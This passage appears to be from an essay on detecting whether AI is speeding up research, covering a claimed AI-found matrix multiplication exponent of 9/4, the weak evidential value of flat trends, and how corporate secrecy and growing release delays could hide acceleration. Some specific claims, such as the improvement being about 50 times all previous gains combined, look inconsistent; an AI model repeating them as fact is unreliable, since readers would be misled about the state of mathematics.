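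In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The October method lowered the exponent by 0.12, about 50 times as much as the six previous improvements combined.

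The flat reading in August was weak evidence because improvements were so rare. Six in 14 years is an average of 0.27 in the seven and a half months of 2026 that the survey covered. If improvements come at random, the chance of seeing none in that time is 77%, or 45% if AI had already tripled the rate. The likelihood ratio of a flat reading was therefore about 0.6, which would lower a 20% probability that AI had tripled the rate only to about 13%.

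A steady trend is more informative in fields where improvements are small and frequent. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish test many changes a year, so a tripled rate of improvement would soon be visible. Its steady trend is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the development of chess software, though this could be because nobody has spent much money trying to use AI for this.

The exponent cannot fall any further, because OpenAI's proof settles its value. By 2028, the series will show several years without progress, even though AI solved the problem completely. Researchers should therefore check whether improvement is still possible before treating a flat series as evidence against acceleration.

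The result is not direct evidence of a feedback loop either. AI training relies heavily on matrix multiplication, but the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get larger. A method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes AI companies use.

### How secrecy hides acceleration

Developers usually publish the vulnerabilities they fix so that users know to update, and mathematicians publish proofs to get credit. An AI company that finds a better training algorithm, however, has good reason to keep it from competitors. Even if AI had sped up all three kinds of discovery equally, the public record would show little change in algorithms. METR thinks it quite plausible that companies are finding efficiency gains at an increasing rate without disclosing them.

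Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI research may also have lowered its score in the nanoGPT contest.

Release dates can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles its time horizon every three months, and the company waits two months before releasing each model. If the delay stays constant, the public trend lags by two months but has the same slope. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, however, the public sees only eight months of internal progress in that year, and the horizon appears to double every 4.5 months. A company that shortened its delays would make public progress appear to accelerate even if the pace of research had not changed.

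If companies published the dates when their staff first got each model, analysts could correct this error by plotting capability against those dates. Companies could also report the size and date of each algorithmic efficiency gain a year or two late, without describing the method. Competitors would learn little from this, and outsiders could see whether the gains were coming faster.
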